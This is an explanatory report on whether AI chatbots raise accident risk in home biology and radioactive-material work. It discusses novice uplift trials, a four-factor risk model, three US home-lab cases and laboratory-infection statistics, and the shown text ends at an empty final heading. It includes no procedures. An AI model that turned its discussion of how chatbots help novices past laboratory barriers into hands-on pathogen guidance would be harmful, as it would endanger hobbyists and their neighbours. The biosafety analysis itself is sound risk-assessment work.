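# Does AI assistance raise the risk of biological or nuclear accidents in home laboratories, and by how much?

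## What is a basement-scale accident, and how could AI change its risk?

AI assistance probably makes accidental infections and exposures in home biology somewhat more likely than they are with the internet alone. The size of the increase is unknown because the main laboratory trials counted the tasks beginners completed but did not count accidents. The added risk looks smaller with radioactive material, because amateurs are limited mostly by a lack of material, which advice does not supply.

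By most accounts, the do-it-yourself biology movement began in large American cities in the early 2000s, and its members work in garages, kitchens and shared spaces on projects such as biosensors and glowing plants, as *Make your own laboratory* (2025) describes. Since late 2022, they have also been able to ask questions of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from large amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) lists both artificial intelligence and do-it-yourself biology under emerging technologies and potential threats.

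### Accidents, attacks and licensed laboratories

An accident is an unintended infection, exposure, contamination or release, whatever the purpose of the work. It is basement-scale when it results from work by one person or a small group in a home, garage or rented room, with private resources and no institutional oversight. WHO's glossary also counts loss and theft of material as accidents, but it classes an exposure that harms nobody as an incident or "near miss", which staff should report so that the laboratory can improve. A home laboratory has nobody to report to, so it makes more sense to count an exposure there as an accident, even if it harms nobody.

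An accident differs from an attack in that the harm is unintended. Someone who grows a pathogen to hurt people and infects himself by mistake has had an accident, but releasing it on purpose would be an attack. Self-experimentation is harder to classify. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) reports that some biohackers have injected themselves with homemade genetic material. The injection is deliberate, but a resulting infection would not be, so it would count as an accident.

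Accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (2026) treats laboratory accidents as failures of biosafety, which call for good management and physical containment, whereas terrorism and misuse by insiders call for vetting and monitoring people. Most research on AI and biology is about attackers. Some of it also applies to accidents, since a model that can teach an attacker a technique can teach it to a hobbyist. But the hobbyist does not want anyone to get hurt, including himself, and will often take safety advice if he gets it. *Unmet Expectations* (2025), a survey of life scientists, follows WHO in using the term "dual-use information risks" for cases where shared information makes it easier for others to cause harm, by accident or by design. An LLM's answer to a question about laboratory work can carry this risk.

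People also confuse basement accidents with accidents in licensed laboratories. The latter are far better documented, but their rates can't simply be applied to homes because the surroundings are so different. A university or company laboratory in the United States works under rules from the government and from its own institution. Home experiments mostly fall outside both, and Mehlman and colleagues note that the Food and Drug Administration might need a warrant to inspect somebody's house. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, found that American research oversight worked mainly through federal funding, which a person paying for his own experiments does not have. The exception she lists is the federal register for certain high-risk pathogens and toxins, which binds anyone who holds them. Community laboratories, which are shared spaces open to amateurs, fall between homes and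 licensed laboratories, and usually have safety rules and experienced members on hand.

Biosafety levels show what a home lacks. They are a graded set of precautions, and ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a page from the US government's health-preparedness agency, sets them out roughly as follows:

| Level | What the laboratory handles | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Agents not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults | Basic good practice, surfaces that are easy to clean |
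| BSL-2 | Agents of moderate risk if someone swallows or inhales them or gets them on the skin | Sinks, eyewash, self-closing doors that lock, a way to decontaminate waste |
| BSL-3 | Agents that may travel through the air and kill | Sealed or airflow-controlled cabinets for all experiments, air that flows inward |
| BSL-4 | Agents with a high risk of airborne infection and life-threatening disease, without vaccine or treatment | All of the above in an isolated zone, with full-body suits or fully enclosed cabinets |

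A tidy kitchen can come close to biosafety level 1, but not level 3. The usual danger in basement biology is that somebody does level 2 work in a level 1 room, perhaps without knowing it. In a professional laboratory, a risk assessment of the organism and the procedure determines the precautions. At home, the only person available to make that assessment is the one eager to do the experiment.

### The internet baseline

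A fair estimate of AI's effect on accident risk compares what a person does with AI to the internet baseline, which is what the same person could have done with search engines, videos, papers and forums but no AI. If someone falls ill after an experiment that ChatGPT helped to plan, that alone proves very little about ChatGPT, because he might have found the same protocol on a video site, made the same mistake and caught the same infection.

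That baseline is high. Batalis points out that much of what a chatbot offers was already available in laboratory guides, teaching materials for amateur biologists and YouTube videos. Scientific papers offer even more, because they include enough detail for others to repeat the work. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) traces alarm about home laboratories to a 2003 article in which Rob Carlson, a synthetic biologist, wrote that "the advent of the home molecular laboratory is not far off." Crediting AI with everything an amateur can now do would overstate its effect, because it would include what amateurs can learn from material that people have put online over two decades.

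Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way for biology problems that people solve on a computer. Tests in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological material, are more informative about accidents. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked whether novices, people with little or no hands-on experience, could use AI to complete wet-lab tasks that they otherwise couldn't.

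*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which randomly assigned 153 novices to use either LLMs and the internet or the internet only. The internet-only group, which served as the baseline, could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube and read discussion forums, but could not post on them or message anyone. They therefore had slightly less help than real amateurs, who can ask strangers. Four of the 76 people in this group also admitted to some use of AI tools, so the baseline was not entirely free of AI. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

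A video can beat a system that answers nearly any question in biology, probably because much of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgment that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Beginners can pick up some of it by watching someone do the work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the group that ran the trial, compares the gap between book knowledge and laboratory skill to that between memorising a driver's manual and driving. AI systems also have trouble with tacit knowledge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tested them on real laboratory protocols, found that they did worse on tasks that called for it or for an expert's sense of the best approach.

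Tacit knowledge, such as how to handle a culture cleanly, makes an experiment work and also helps keep the culture off the person. A beginner who learns enough to make the experiment work may also learn some of the skill needed to stay safe, or may learn just enough to grow something he does not know how to contain. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) uses "real uplift" for cases where an AI system raises an untrained person's practical skill to competence at a complex task. Such uplift does not translate directly into risk, because a newly competent person could do more hazardous work but do it more carefully.

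### Four factors

To see how those two effects trade off, it helps to write the risk down. WHO defines risk as the likelihood of an incident combined with the severity of its consequences. For basement-scale accidents the likelihood splits naturally into three parts, which gives

R = N × h × a × S

where R is the expected harm in a year, N the number of people who attempt hazardous work in that year, h the chance that an attempt reaches a hazardous stage, a the chance of an accident once it does, and S the average harm per accident. A hazardous stage is any point at which the person is handling something that could infect, poison or irradiate somebody.

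Earlier work on deliberate attack also breaks biological risk into a chain. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models an attacker who has to succeed at a series of independent steps. In the model, when there are many steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source. For accidents, the lesson applies to h, because if AI removes steps or makes them easy, the many people who are poorly equipped gain the most.

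N could rise because chatbots are inviting. Batalis suggests that their conversational tone and simple interface may appeal particularly to non-experts, and a person who would never have read a methods section may well start a conversation. The decision to start a project depends more on how much help people expect than on how much they would actually get. Over the eight weeks of the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without LLMs came to believe more strongly that LLMs would have helped them, while those with LLMs came to believe it less. Someone deciding whether to start is in the same position as the people without LLMs. But a model that refuses, or explains that the plan needs containment no spare room can provide, may lead some people to give up before they buy anything.

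AI raises h if it carries beginners past the points where they used to give up. The trial gives some support for this, though the overall benefit was modest and uncertain. AI lowers h when its errors make an experiment fail at the planning stage, before it reaches a hazard. In the same trial, the models often gave incorrect designs and materials for one of the harder tasks. This protection is unreliable because it weakens as the models improve.

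The same kind of error has the opposite effect on a. A mistake about containment can infect someone, rather than just waste a week as a design mistake would. *BioPRM* (2026), which tests an automated checker of biological protocols, warns that wrong judgments about a procedure may lead to unsafe decisions. Omissions may be more insidious because a novice has no way to notice them. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of AI systems on genetic design, the systems usually made the requested change but often missed a second change that the experiment needed. In one task, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, two recent OpenAI models, corrected the first of two related designs every time, but no system ever corrected the second. These were design failures, not safety failures, but a missing safety step in an otherwise sound plan would look much the same to a beginner. However, an LLM can also immediately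 answer the questions of a worried amateur who has no biosafety officer to ask. Its warning to stop, based on a photograph, could prevent an accident that no web page would have.

The last factor, S, depends on what the person is working with and what happens in the hours after the accident. AI could raise S by helping a beginner work with a more dangerous organism, so that the same mistake does more harm. It could lower S by telling someone who has just been exposed to see a doctor immediately and say what they were handling, which an embarrassed amateur might otherwise put off.

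Since the question is about what AI adds, the useful quantity is a ratio. With primed letters for the values with AI and plain letters for the internet baseline,

R′/R = (N′/N) × (h′/h) × (a′/a) × (S′/S)

A rise in one factor can cancel a fall in another, so evidence about a single factor does not show whether overall risk rises or falls. The factors also do not move independently. If AI brings in people who are less careful than existing hobbyists, the average a rises even though no individual has become more careless. If it lets a beginner reach a more dangerous stage, h and S rise together. The formula also needs separate values for separate kinds of work, because an average over thousands of people growing harmless yeast and one person growing a serious pathogen would describe neither.

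### Organisms and radioactive material

A more basic reason to treat biology and nuclear work separately is that the main barriers differ. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory draw this contrast in discussing deliberate threats, but it also holds for accidents. Nuclear controls can concentrate on fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, because it is scarce and states guard it. Biological hazards start from things that are abundant in nature, and the main barrier for a novice is skill. An AI system might plausibly teach that skill, but it cannot supply fissile material.

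Most radioactive material is not fissile, and some of it is less tightly controlled than fissile material, so an amateur can still expose himself or contaminate a house. The material can travel on dust and shoes, but it decays, and unless the experiment itself sets off nuclear reactions, the hazard is limited by what he obtained. By contrast, a trace of bacteria can grow to fill a flask overnight, and an infection can pass to people who have never been near the flask, so the harm from a biological accident has no fixed relation to the amount that caused it.

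## Who does biology at home, and what has gone wrong?

Nobody has counted the people who do biology at home, so N, the number who attempt hazardous work in a year, starts as a guess. Community laboratories are the most visible part of this population. The DIYbiosphere, an open database maintained by the amateur network DIYbio.org, lists 64 of them and more than 30 active groups worldwide, and the true number is probably higher.

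### The amateurs

Two synthetic biologists founded DIYbio.org in 2008 so that people could share protocols and ideas. Shared laboratories such as Genspace in Brooklyn and BioCurious in Silicon Valley followed in the early 2010s and gave hobbyists access to the kind of equipment that universities and companies have. Surveys suggest that a good share of the people who use these laboratories hold advanced degrees in the natural sciences. The laboratories also run hands-on workshops, so beginners work alongside people who can watch them and tell them to stop.

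Most home biology is low-risk. A typical first project is to make a harmless laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* glow, which free online guides explain from start to finish. But surveys of the movement reach its members, so they are a poor guide to people who work alone in a garage and have never joined a group. Those people are also the most likely to have only a chatbot to ask.

No directory lists people who do biology alone at home. One clue to how many there could be is the cost of starting. One published estimate puts a plausible home wet lab at as little as $16,000, which a keen hobbyist with savings could afford. The estimate's author withheld the method for fear of helping someone do harm, so nobody else can check the figure or tell whether it includes a safety cabinet and proper waste disposal. If it doesn't, a safe lab would cost more. Accidents could also happen in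 labs that cost less than $16,000, because growing bacteria takes much less equipment than engineering them.

Amateur biologists are unevenly spread across countries, partly because regulations differ. The United States has the most developed amateur community and the lightest regulation. Canada's public health agency keeps in touch with amateur groups, but those groups can't get federal research money and rely on universities for space. In Britain, activity seems to have peaked around 2016 or 2017, and several community laboratories have since closed. The decline came after 2014, when the British safety regulator began requiring notice from anyone modifying an organism. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the decline, since volunteer projects close for many reasons, including rent.

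Self-experimenters only partly overlap with these groups. A few biohackers have injected themselves with genetic material they made at home. It is now much more common to inject peptides (short chains of amino acids) that no regulator has approved. Sellers label them for research use only, and buyers prepare them at home and get dosing advice on Reddit and Discord. In 2024 and 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent more than 50 warning letters to vendors and to pharmacies that mix such products, and in June 2025 federal agents raided a major American reseller.

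A contaminated peptide injection could infect the user, but the peptides themselves cannot multiply or spread to anyone else. Most peptide users never culture an organism, so counting them as home biologists would greatly increase N while adding few people who could start an outbreak.

### Reedley

Three American cases have most shaped the public's view of home laboratories. The first was an unlicensed business, and the second was a garage that seems to have held the remains of a business. Only the third involved an amateur, and the trouble came from chemicals.

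In Reedley, a town of about 25,000 people near Fresno, California, a code enforcement officer noticed a putrid smell and a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) reports that the warehouse contained COVID-19 tests, housing for 1,000 laboratory mice, and vials with labels such as "Malaria" and "HIV". The discovery became national news in 2023 and led to a congressional investigation and a debate about how few laws govern small private laboratories.

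Jia Bei Zhu, whose company sold COVID-19 tests, ran the lab. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the company bought faulty tests from China and passed them off as American. It had also tried and failed to make its own, and the mice and organisms were left over from that attempt. In mid-2022, a customer who was suing the company obtained a court-ordered inspection of its earlier premises in Fresno. The inspection turned up pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, and an animal room that was not sealed off from the rest of the building. Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and renamed it.

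The staff were as untrained as any hobbyist. They had previously sold mobile phones, worked in supermarkets and looked after children, and prosecutors say that Zhu hired people who would not ask questions. Several testified that they went along with the fraud because they were afraid of losing their jobs, and that they feared he would hurt them if they disobeyed. Such workers are unlikely to report a spill or to know that it matters.

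It is not certain what the vials contained. Newsweek reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified potentially infectious agents, including HIV, hepatitis B and C, malaria, dengue virus and the virus that causes COVID-19. But a House committee complained that the CDC had refused to test any samples. If that is right, the list is based largely on the containers' labels.

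The best-known item is a freezer labelled "Ebola". The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says in *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* that the CDC's search missed this freezer and that local officials found it later. The CDC replied that the freezer was no cause for concern and needed no testing before its destruction. The committee has a political interest in making the case look sinister, but its complaint is fair on this point because nobody can now find out what was inside. News reports still mention the freezer alongside HIV and tuberculosis, as though tests had confirmed the label.

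The FDA, the CDC and the FBI concluded that the animals and organisms posed no risk to people. That seems at odds with the description of pathogens in soda bottles, and the prosecutors do not explain in their statement how the agencies reached this conclusion. The agencies may have meant the risk to the public once officials had control of the building. The prosecutors do not mention anyone catching an infection there.

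In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu on all 12 counts, which covered fraud, distributing misbranded and adulterated tests, and lying to the FDA. None of the counts concerned how he kept the organisms. The court has postponed his sentencing more than once. KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) gives the latest dates as 16 November for his motion for a new trial and 14 December for sentencing.

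No investigator has reported that AI played a part. It could hardly have contributed much, because the inspectors saw the organisms in mid-2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Las Vegas

On 31 January 2026, police and the FBI searched a house in east Las Vegas that its manager rented to short-term guests. WSOC-TV reported that the locked garage held refrigerators, vials of unknown liquids, a centrifuge, a safety hood and gallon containers of a red-brown liquid. Officers took about 1,000 samples, which went to a federal laboratory in Maryland for testing.

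The house is linked to Reedley through Zhu. County property records list its owner as a company registered to David He, one of Zhu's aliases, according to KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty*. Zhu had been in custody since 2023. His lawyer said Zhu had nothing to do with any laboratory in the house, and as of May 2026 prosecutors had not charged him over it.

This is the only one of the three cases in which people say the biological material made them ill. The tip came from a house cleaner. According to court records that Spears obtained (*Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage*), she said that she and a colleague had each fallen "deathly ill" in April 2025, about five days after going into the garage. They had trouble breathing, their muscles ached, and they were too tired to get out of bed. She also said that the manager's wife and several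 people staying in the house had been sick, and that one woman had gone to hospital with severe breathing problems.

The test results neither confirm nor rule out a link. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* quotes the FBI's local head as saying most of the items were consistent with parts for medical test kits. The rest included components of influenza vaccines and some older influenza samples. Genetic sequencing showed the influenza was neither new nor engineered, and the FBI saw no sign of a continuing public threat. Investigators also found many biological samples marked with personal details from local medical facilities.

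Influenza would fit the symptoms, but so would dozens of ordinary infections and some chemical fumes. Flu symptoms usually appear within four days, so a delay of about five days is slightly long. A virus in a sealed vial also has no obvious way of reaching someone who walks past it. No one has said what was in the patient samples, which might seem a likelier source, and it is also unclear how anything could have got out of them. No public report describes a medical test on any of the people who fell ill, and about nine months had passed by the time the cleaner spoke to the FBI on 9 January 2026. Her account is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of a laboratory-acquired infection.

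The charges don't settle the matter either. Nevada charged the property manager with one felony count of improper disposal of hazardous waste, under a law that also covers weapons of mass destruction, but the waste was a common acid, not an organism. He also faced federal charges over guns found at his own home. KTNV's *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped* reported that a court later dismissed those charges without prejudice, meaning that prosecutors may bring them again. The state charge was then still pending, with a court date of 4 June 2026.

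Nobody has shown that anyone was doing experiments in the house, so the garage doesn't prove that a private person can now set up a working wet lab at home. The evidence suggests that it was used for storage. Investigators thought the materials might be left over from Zhu's business in Reedley, or from a medical laboratory that he had planned in Las Vegas and abandoned. If it was only storage, the person who created the hazard was in jail, and the people exposed to it were cleaners and paying guests who didn't know what was in the garage. A hobbyist who loses interest and leaves a full freezer behind could create the same problem on a smaller scale.

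Nobody has reported any use of AI here. An LLM would have had little to contribute to leaving boxes in a garage.

### Irvine

The third case does involve an amateur. On 23 February 2026, a landlord in Irvine, California, reported suspicious materials in a rented house. Firefighters found what they took to be a homemade laboratory, with signs that it had caught fire, according to FOX 11's *Irvine home lab searched by FBI belongs to teen researching cancer* (2026). The laboratory belonged to a 17-year-old in his fourth year at the University of California, Irvine. Police said that a juvenile had been mixing unknown chemicals.

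CBS News' *College student's experiment at the center of FBI investigation in Irvine* cites a source who said there was an indication of a possible nerve agent, which was worrying in combination with written material in the house. The FBI sent people in protective suits, and the National Guard sent a team that specialises in weapons of mass destruction. The family spent more than a week out of their home while the state's toxic-substances department led the clean-up. The family's lawyer called the chemicals "completely innocuous". Investigators arrested nobody and have not publicly confirmed a nerve agent.

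In CBS News' *Southern California teen whose home laboratory sparked FBI investigation speaks*, the student said that he was looking for treatments for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, that anyone could buy such chemicals online, and that he had been safe throughout. Elaine Bernal, a chemistry professor at California State University, Long Beach, watched the videos he had posted of his experiments and said that the work belonged in a proper laboratory because of the danger of fire or explosion. She also worried about the waste and about gases reaching neighbours with breathing problems.

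Both could be right about the facts. The chemicals may have been legal, and the student may have known more chemistry than most adults, but the house was still the wrong place for the work. His lawyer said he did experiments at home because he "doesn't always have a lab accessible." In the rented house he lacked ventilation, storage and anyone with the authority to say no, and his university education did not provide them.

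Silva (2026) reported in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* that hazmat crews had gone to another of the family's homes in July. The student was by then 18 and had graduated, and the lawyer called the incident a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. About a week after the February search, FOX 11 had reported that nobody faced charges over it.

The Irvine case falls outside the subject of this report because the reported hazard was chemical and involved no organism or radioactive material. Of the three cases, though, it is the closest to what people tend to imagine when they worry about AI and home biology, which is a young, able person working alone and sure that he is being careful. A chatbot could have helped him plan or warned him about fumes, but there is no public sign that it did either. He says that he gave investigators his phone, so they may know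 more than they have said.

### Infections on record

Amateur biology seems to have caused no confirmed infection or release. Reedley and Las Vegas are not exceptions, because a business left the material in Reedley, and probably in Las Vegas too, and no laboratory test has linked anyone's illness to either place.

That is only mildly reassuring, because most amateur infections would probably go undetected or unreported. A hobbyist has no safety officer to tell and no duty to report, and may fear a fine, eviction or a visit from a hazardous-materials team. Most laboratory infections also resemble more common illnesses. A person with a fever and an upset stomach will assume he has food poisoning, and a doctor who doesn't know about the home laboratory has no reason to order an unusual test.

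Outsiders found all three sites by chance, and no doctor or public health agency had detected them beforehand. An officer saw a hose, a cleaner noticed a hospital-like smell, and a landlord found odd materials in his house. The Las Vegas cleaners believed the garage had made them ill, but the FBI didn't hear about it until the following January. A hobbyist who owns his house, keeps the place tidy and grows something odourless could go undetected for years.

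A little arithmetic shows how much the empty record can tell us. Let λ be the yearly chance that one amateur catches an infection from the work, T the number of person-years of amateur work so far, and q the chance that such an infection becomes publicly known. If infections occur independently, the expected number of known cases is λqT, and the probability of seeing none at all is

P(none) = e^(−λqT)

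This falls below 5% once λqT exceeds about 3, so an empty record lets us reject only values of λ above about 3/(qT) at the usual 95% level.

Nobody knows how many amateurs are active, but suppose for illustration that there have been 2,000, or about thirty for each listed community laboratory, and that each has worked for five years. Then T = 10,000 person-years. If every infection became known, an empty record would mean that the yearly risk per person was below about 3 in 10,000. If only one infection in a hundred became known, the yearly risk could be as high as 3 in 100, an alarming level, and the record could still be empty.

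The value of q depends on the accident. A mild stomach infection in one person will almost never make the news, but a cluster of severe illness among neighbours probably would, because hospitals and health departments look for such clusters. The lack of reports is therefore very weak evidence that minor infections are rare, but stronger evidence that amateurs have not caused serious outbreaks with any regularity over the past two decades. The lack of past reports is weaker evidence about the future if the people or their projects are changing.

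### Whether AI brings in more people

In the best-known story of AI-assisted amateur biology, which spread worldwide in 2026, an Australian dog owner used a chatbot to help design a cancer vaccine for his pet. It shows that a determined outsider can now help plan work that used to require a specialist. It shows much less about home laboratories, because university scientists made the vaccine, while the owner did reading and computing and persuaded people to help. This arrangement is close to ideal for limiting accident risk, because the amateur worked at a keyboard and the biological material was in a professional laboratory.

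Stories like this will become more common whether or not the number of amateurs grows. Reporters like stories about AI, so a project that involves a chatbot gets coverage that the same project would not have had in 2015. And as people use chatbots for more things, nearly every home project will eventually be "AI-assisted" in some sense. Showing that AI has increased N would require counts of participants from before and after chatbots became common, and some reason to think that the difference was not due to something else.

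No such count seems to exist. The directory figure of 64 laboratories is for a single point in time, and it may leave out people whom ChatGPT drew into biology, since they might see no need to join a laboratory. The only reasonably clear change over time is the British decline, which began well before chatbots. It suggests that rules, and perhaps premises and money, can change the numbers considerably without AI. Falling equipment prices could also raise them.

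Growth in a risky biological practice while chatbots are becoming popular doesn't by itself show that chatbots caused it. Injecting peptides, for example, spread among people with no training during those years, but accounts of the practice attribute the advice to Reddit and Discord, which are part of the internet baseline. Some users surely ask chatbots as well. The two influences can't be separated using the FDA's warning letters, which reflect the agency's level of enforcement more than the number of people who inject themselves.

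The randomised trials do not measure whether AI leads more people to try biology. Hong and colleagues recruited a fixed number of novices and gave them a laboratory, so their trial could measure only how far people get once they have started. To measure whether AI makes people start, researchers would have to offer a chatbot to some people with a passing interest in biology and not to others, then compare how many in each group signed up for a class, joined a community laboratory or bought equipment. The design is simple, but nobody appears to have run such a study. It would be slow, and it would have to be large because most people in both groups would do nothing.

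Until someone does, the ratio N′/N is a matter of judgment. It is probably somewhat above 1, because chatbots make biology less intimidating and have probably led some people to try it. But the people who are easiest to draw in are likely to want easy, harmless projects, such as making bacteria glow, and even a large rise in those would add almost nothing to the number of serious accidents. That number depends much more on how many newcomers go on to handle something that can infect them.

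A change in where people work could matter as much as a change in their number. Before chatbots, a beginner who got stuck had a strong reason to visit a community laboratory and ask someone, and he would also pick up its safety rules there. If a chatbot answers well enough to save him the trip, he stays at home. N would not change, but a, the chance of an accident once the work turns hazardous, would rise because there would be no colleague at the next bench to notice that he isn't wearing gloves.

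## How often do laboratory accidents happen, and how far do they spread?

People in licensed laboratories still catch infections from their work, even with colleagues, safety officers and ventilated cabinets. Some of these infections are reported in journals and government databases, whereas home laboratories keep no accident statistics. Records from licensed laboratories are therefore the best available guide to a, the chance of an accident once work becomes hazardous, and to how far the harm then spreads.

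### What the reviews count

In *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, safety databases and online reports for infections caught through laboratory work. They found 309, eight of them fatal. They also found 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment, and in 12 of those it reached the outside world. About four in five infections involved moderate-risk organisms, which require biosafety level 2. One likely reason is that strict rules keep most people from working with more dangerous organisms.

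The total depends heavily on how researchers search. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the period to 2024 and found 712 infections, more than twice the earlier total. Three more years can hardly explain such a large increase, so the newer search probably found many infections that the older one missed.

*Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues, 2025) reports about 11,900 infections since 1974, but 10,528 of them came from one leak at a factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019. China therefore accounts for 89% of the infections but only 4% of the incidents, while the United States accounts for 4% of the infections and 38% of the incidents. Which country looks more dangerous depends on whether one compares infections or incidents, and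 neither figure is adjusted for how much laboratory work each country does.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) lists 71 events involving pathogens that could serve as weapons or that need similar safeguards. A few were deliberate attacks or weapons tests rather than accidents. The largest group is accidents in research laboratories.

It is hard to say what usually causes laboratory infections. Blacksell and colleagues attributed 69% of infections to procedural errors, such as poor technique, the wrong protective equipment or too little training, and about 7% each to needles and spills. But 150 of the infections attributed to procedural errors involved *Salmonella* Typhimurium, and most of those came from one outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories. Excluding *Salmonella* Typhimurium infections, the share due to procedural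 errors falls to about 41%.

The death rate is just as hard to estimate. Eight deaths among 309 infections is 2.6%. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* cites a count of published American cases from 2000 to 2009 with four deaths among 34 infections, or 12%. Doctors are more likely to write up a death than a mild illness such as diarrhoea, so the true rate is probably lower than either figure.

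### From counts to rates

The worldwide reviews count infections but cannot give an infection rate, because nobody knows how many people handle pathogens. A rate is the count divided by the number of people who could have fallen ill and the time they spent at risk. Three hundred infections in twenty years would be a high rate among a thousand workers but a very low one among ten million.

They also miss most infections. Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, and workers who expect blame have good reason not to report them. The best evidence of how many infections are missed comes from an anonymous Belgian survey that Manheim and Lewis describe. It found 74 to 95 laboratory infections from 2007 to 2012, in addition to three that were already public, so only about one in thirty had become public.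 Hobbyists have even less reason to report, so the earlier guess that one infection in a hundred becomes known looks reasonable for them, and may even be too high.

A rough rate is possible for one group of Americans, the people whom the government approves to work with its listed high-risk pathogens and toxins. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, give 11 infections among them from 2004 to 2010 and 10,639 approved workers in 2010. If the workforce was about that size throughout, the yearly rate was

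11 / (7 × 10,639) ≈ 1.5 per 10,000 people

None of the 11 died or infected anyone else. The true rate for people at the bench is probably higher, because not everyone with approval handles the organisms every week and some infections go unreported. Still, these are vetted, trained staff in some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world. No amateur infections are on record, but even if none had been missed, that would not rule out a rate twice as high as the staff's.

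Canada has the most complete reporting system. Anyone who works there with organisms of moderate risk or above needs a licence, and the law requires licence holders to report exposures. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counts 71 confirmed incidents that year, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences. One led to a confirmed infection and two to suspected ones. This is a rate and not just a count, but it is measured per licence. A licence may cover anywhere from two people to two hundred, and the system does not record how many.

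*Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada* (Tran, Abalos and colleagues, 2026) uses nine years of the same data to track what happened to people after reported exposures. Of 1,058 people, 36 (3.4%) developed a confirmed or suspected infection or had antibodies that pointed to one. For 11 of the 36, the laboratory could not determine how the organism had entered their bodies. People who don't know they have had an accident can't act on advice about what to do after one, whether it comes from a chatbot or a safety officer.

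Canada also has a licence category for do-it-yourself biology, which covers people who experiment outside any institution. None of the 1,058 people belonged to it. This is weak evidence that home experiments are safe, because the category may be small and the surveillance leaves out unlicensed laboratories. Someone who grows bacteria in a basement without telling anyone is unlikely to have applied for a licence.

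### Beginners in teaching laboratories

Students resemble home biologists more closely than approved staff do. They are new to the work, often handle organisms of moderate risk, and go home to families who don't work in the laboratory.

In October 2010, the American network that tracks food-borne bacteria detected a cluster of *Salmonella* infections with the same genetic pattern. New Mexico soon identified three patients, a student and two children of students who were taking microbiology at two community colleges. CDC's *2011 Salmonella Outbreak Associated with Lab Exposure* (2012) gives the final count as 109 people in 38 states, with a median age of 21. Twelve percent went to hospital, and one person died.

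Investigators compared 32 of the patients with 64 people who had had other illnesses. In the week before they fell ill, 60% of the patients had been in contact with a microbiology laboratory, compared with 2% of the other group. This is strong evidence that laboratories were a source of the infections, but some of the 109 patients may have caught the strain from food, since it is normally found in up to four people a week across the country.

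Matluk, Grieser and colleagues (2013), in *Salmonella Typhimurium Infections Associated with a Community College Microbiology Laboratory*, traced two more infections in Maine to the bacteria that the patients had used in class. Food Safety News' *CDC reports 42 salmonella typhimurium illnesses linked to labs* (2014) describes an outbreak of 41 cases that began in November 2013, mostly in people aged 21 or under, of whom 36% went to hospital. CDC's *Lab Advisory* (2017) reports that another 24 people fell ill in 16 states in 2017, and six of them needed hospital care. The youngest was less than a year old, according to *24 sickened in salmonella outbreak linked to laboratories in 16 states*, so the outbreak reached at least one person who was not a student.

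The three multistate outbreaks infected 174 people in total and killed one. The number of students who took microbiology in those years must be very large, so the risk to any one student was probably small, though nobody has calculated it. The outbreaks show that beginners can infect themselves and their children with an ordinary teaching organism even when an instructor supervises the lab work.

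barfblog's *24 sick in 16 states* reported mundane mistakes in the 2017 outbreak: people had worked without gloves or coats, had not washed their hands, and had used the same pens and notebooks inside and outside the laboratory. After the 2010–11 outbreak, CDC surveyed laboratories with and without illnesses and found that their safety policies were similar. However, staff in the laboratories with illnesses knew less about biosafety training materials, and those without illnesses were more likely to teach people the symptoms of *Salmonella* infection. An LLM can easily supply that kind of knowledge, but this may not get students to wash their hands, since every one of these laboratories presumably had a rule about it.

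Canadian figures also suggest that beginners do worse, though less clearly. Of the 113 students who had an exposure, eight (7%) developed an infection, compared with 21 of 788 technicians (under 3%). The difference could be due to chance, or to reporting, if hospitals log every doubtful exposure of a technician while universities hear about students only when they fall ill. In *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) found that most of the people affected in nine incidents that led to infections were well educated and had years of experience. But experienced people do most of the work with pathogens, so they would have most of the infections even if they were much safer per hour.

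### Homes compared with licensed laboratories

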